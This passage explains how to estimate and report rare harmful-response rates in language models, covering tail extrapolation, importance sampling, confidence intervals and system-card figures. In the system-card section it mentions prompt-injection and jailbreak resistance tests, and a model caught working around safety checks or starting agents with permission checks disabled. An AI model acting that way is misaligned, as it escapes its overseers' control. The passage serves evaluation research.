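Measuring a small p for thousands of prompts takes an enormous number of samples, so most of these experiments used other probabilities in place of p. For each topic, Jones and colleagues wrote one sentence that gives away a key fact and computed the probability that the model answers with exactly that sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. The errors for the highest p and for the chance of at least one harmful response refer to this probability. For the share of prompts above a threshold, the team used the probability of one keyword, given that the model had already written the start of the sentence.

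The probability of the fixed sentence can be far below p, since a model can give the same information in many other ways. If the ratio between the two were the same for every prompt, the forecasts would only shift by a constant factor. But a prompt that asks for a short answer makes the exact sentence more likely than one that asks for a story, even if both have the same p, so the ten highest-scoring prompts may not be the ten most dangerous. The keyword's probability can instead overestimate p, since it can be high even if the model would almost never begin the sentence.

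Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with repeated sampling. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 10,000 prompts, sampled 100 or 500 responses to each, and checked for a keyword anywhere in the response. When they used up to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for as many as 10,000, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Using the highest value in the test set as the forecast gave an error of a factor of 3.

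Repeated sampling gives better evidence about real responses, but only for fairly large values of p. With 100 samples, the smallest nonzero estimate is 1%, so the highest estimate can grow at most 100-fold before it reaches the limit of 1. Noise also makes the highest of many estimates too high, as it does for the worst prompt in a benchmark, and the fitted line can then predict increasingly dangerous prompts that don't exist. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a way to estimate p with less computation.

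### A test on unseen paraphrases

Angell and colleagues follow that suggestion, using their importance-sampling estimates of p. They ask how likely it is that the worst of n new prompts has a p above some threshold τ. If F is the share of prompts with p at or below τ, and the new prompts are independent draws from the same distribution, all n stay at or below τ with probability Fⁿ. So

P(the worst of n new prompts exceeds τ) = 1 − Fⁿ

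If 1% of tested prompts have a p above 10%, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts does is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

The test of the formula used the 7,725 paraphrases of StrongREJECT requests (25 for each of 309 requests), split at random. About 2,300 served as the evaluation set, and the other 5,400 or so stood in for deployment. F, computed on the evaluation set, reliably approximated the risk in the deployment set at several thresholds.

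The random split makes this much easier than real deployment. A request would be new in the deployment set only if all 25 of its paraphrases landed there, which has a probability of 0.7^25, or about 1 in 7,500. Almost every request therefore had paraphrases on both sides, with seven or eight of the 25 in the evaluation set on average. The test shows that F carries over to new wordings of known requests. Testing whether it carries over to new requests would require keeping all paraphrases of a request on the same side. An even harder test would hold out whole categories of harm.

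The two sides also appear to estimate p the same way. If the steered model doesn't produce some kind of misbehavior, the estimates for both sets will leave it out and will still agree.

Unlike Jones and colleagues, Angell and colleagues don't extend the upper tail, so they needn't assume a straight line. But if no evaluation prompt exceeds τ, F is 1 and their formula gives zero risk for any n. The zero-failure bound is more informative here. With 2,318 prompts at or below τ, up to 0.13% of the population could be above it, so the chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts exceeds τ could be as high as 73%. This bound still treats the paraphrases as independent draws.

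### What recent system cards support

Developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a file tries to redirect the model. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for an earlier model. In tests where the user tries to override the developer's instructions, it resisted 99.99%. The card's description of these tests doesn't give the number of attempts, and the precision depends on it. These are three ways to get 99.99%:

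| Attempts | Failures | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.00025% to 0.056% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.0048% to 0.018% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0081% to 0.012% |

If the 99.99% figure is a simple proportion, it must come from at least 6,667 attempts, because one failure in fewer would round to 99.98% or less. The 99.79% could come from as few as about 470 attempts with one failure, which would give an interval from 0.005% to 1.2% for the failure rate. Even then, the improvement over the earlier model would be convincing, because that model would have failed about 18 times in the same number of attempts. All these intervals assume independent attempts, so they would be too narrow if many attacks targeted the same few tasks.

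OpenAI built the card's main set of harmful conversations from cases that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average production traffic. Readers therefore can't multiply them by the number of users to estimate harmful answers in deployment. The tests also ran without the released product's additional safeguards, so they measure the model alone. The card gives 95% intervals for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and for attackers who adapt over several turns it reports how often the model withstands all N attempts, which is 1 − ASR@N.

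One of its tests comes closer to real use. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's work with Codex, its coding agent, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor. The strength of this evidence depends on the counts. If Astra received 10 flags and its predecessor 20, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from 0.21 to 1.12, which includes 1, meaning no improvement. With 100 and 200 flags, it would run from 0.39 to 0.64. Even zero flags in 54,000 tasks would be compatible with a rate of one incident in 18,000 tasks. OpenAI later added to the card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

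Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 draws on actual use inside the company. Monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks, or starting other agents with permission checks disabled, in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". The card's summary doesn't give the number of monitored completions. To support a true rate below 0.01% with 95% confidence, Anthropic would need about 30,000 completions with no incidents, 47,000 with one, or 78,000 with three. If the monitor catches only half of the incidents, those numbers double.

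The rate of incidents also depends on whether it is counted per completion or per task, because an agent can produce many completions in one task. If an agent produces 200 completions per task and incidents are independent, a rate of 0.01% per completion would mean at least one incident in about 2% of tasks.

The same card shows why every rate should be reported with its sampling configuration. The two models have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. When Anthropic tested harmful requests on its chat website, the safety instructions in the site's system prompt improved the results. A rate measured without those instructions may be too high for the website but accurate for a company that builds on the model without them.

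An older card shows how much a stated interval can reveal. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* gives Claude Opus 4.1 a harmless response rate of 98.76% (± 0.29%) on requests that violate its policies, with one response per request. If the ± is a 95% margin from the simple formula, the number of responses is

1.96² × 0.0124 × 0.9876 / 0.0029² ≈ 5,600

The card also reports separate rates with and without extended reasoning. The same calculation gives about 2,800 responses for each, which fits the total. If the ± is instead one standard error, the total is about 1,500. Either way, the figures support a mean risk of roughly 1% on these test requests. They can't show whether a few requests always get harmful responses or many get them occasionally, because each request got only one response.

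### What a reader needs in order to check a claim

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Prompts and their source | A random sample of traffic supports a claim about that traffic. Prompts chosen for difficulty need weights. |
| Number of prompts K | It limits the precision for prompts outside the benchmark. Variations of one request should count as one cluster. |
| Samples per prompt n | Ten clean samples leave room for a p of 26%, and 1,000 for 0.3%. |
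| Sampling configuration | The model version, system prompt, temperature, truncation, length limit, reasoning setting and safeguards can all change p. |
| Judge and its error rates | False alarms can exceed the real harm, and missed harm makes every bound too low. The cut-off for "harmful" belongs here too. |
| Estimator | "Harmful in 5% of responses" and "harmful at least once in four tries for 5% of prompts" are different claims. With importance sampling, a reader also needs the proposal and the largest weights. |
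| Interval | The method, the confidence level, whether it is one-sided, and whether it covers only the tested prompts or a wider population |
| Stopping rule | An evaluator who stops when the results look good gets a bound that is too low more often than stated. |

Raw counts for each prompt are better still, because readers can then compute their own intervals and apply their own weights.

A complete claim can be short. Suppose an evaluator decides in advance to draw 30,000 prompts at random from August's traffic and sample one response to each, using the live system's configuration and safeguards. People read every response that the judge flags and confirm two as harmful. An earlier test found that the judge catches 80% of harmful responses. The one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the confirmed rate is 0.021%, and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.026%. At 10 million prompts a day, the developer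 should expect at most about 2,600 harmful responses daily, as long as later traffic resembles August's. A reader who believes that the judge catches only half of harmful responses can divide by 0.5 instead and get about 4,200.
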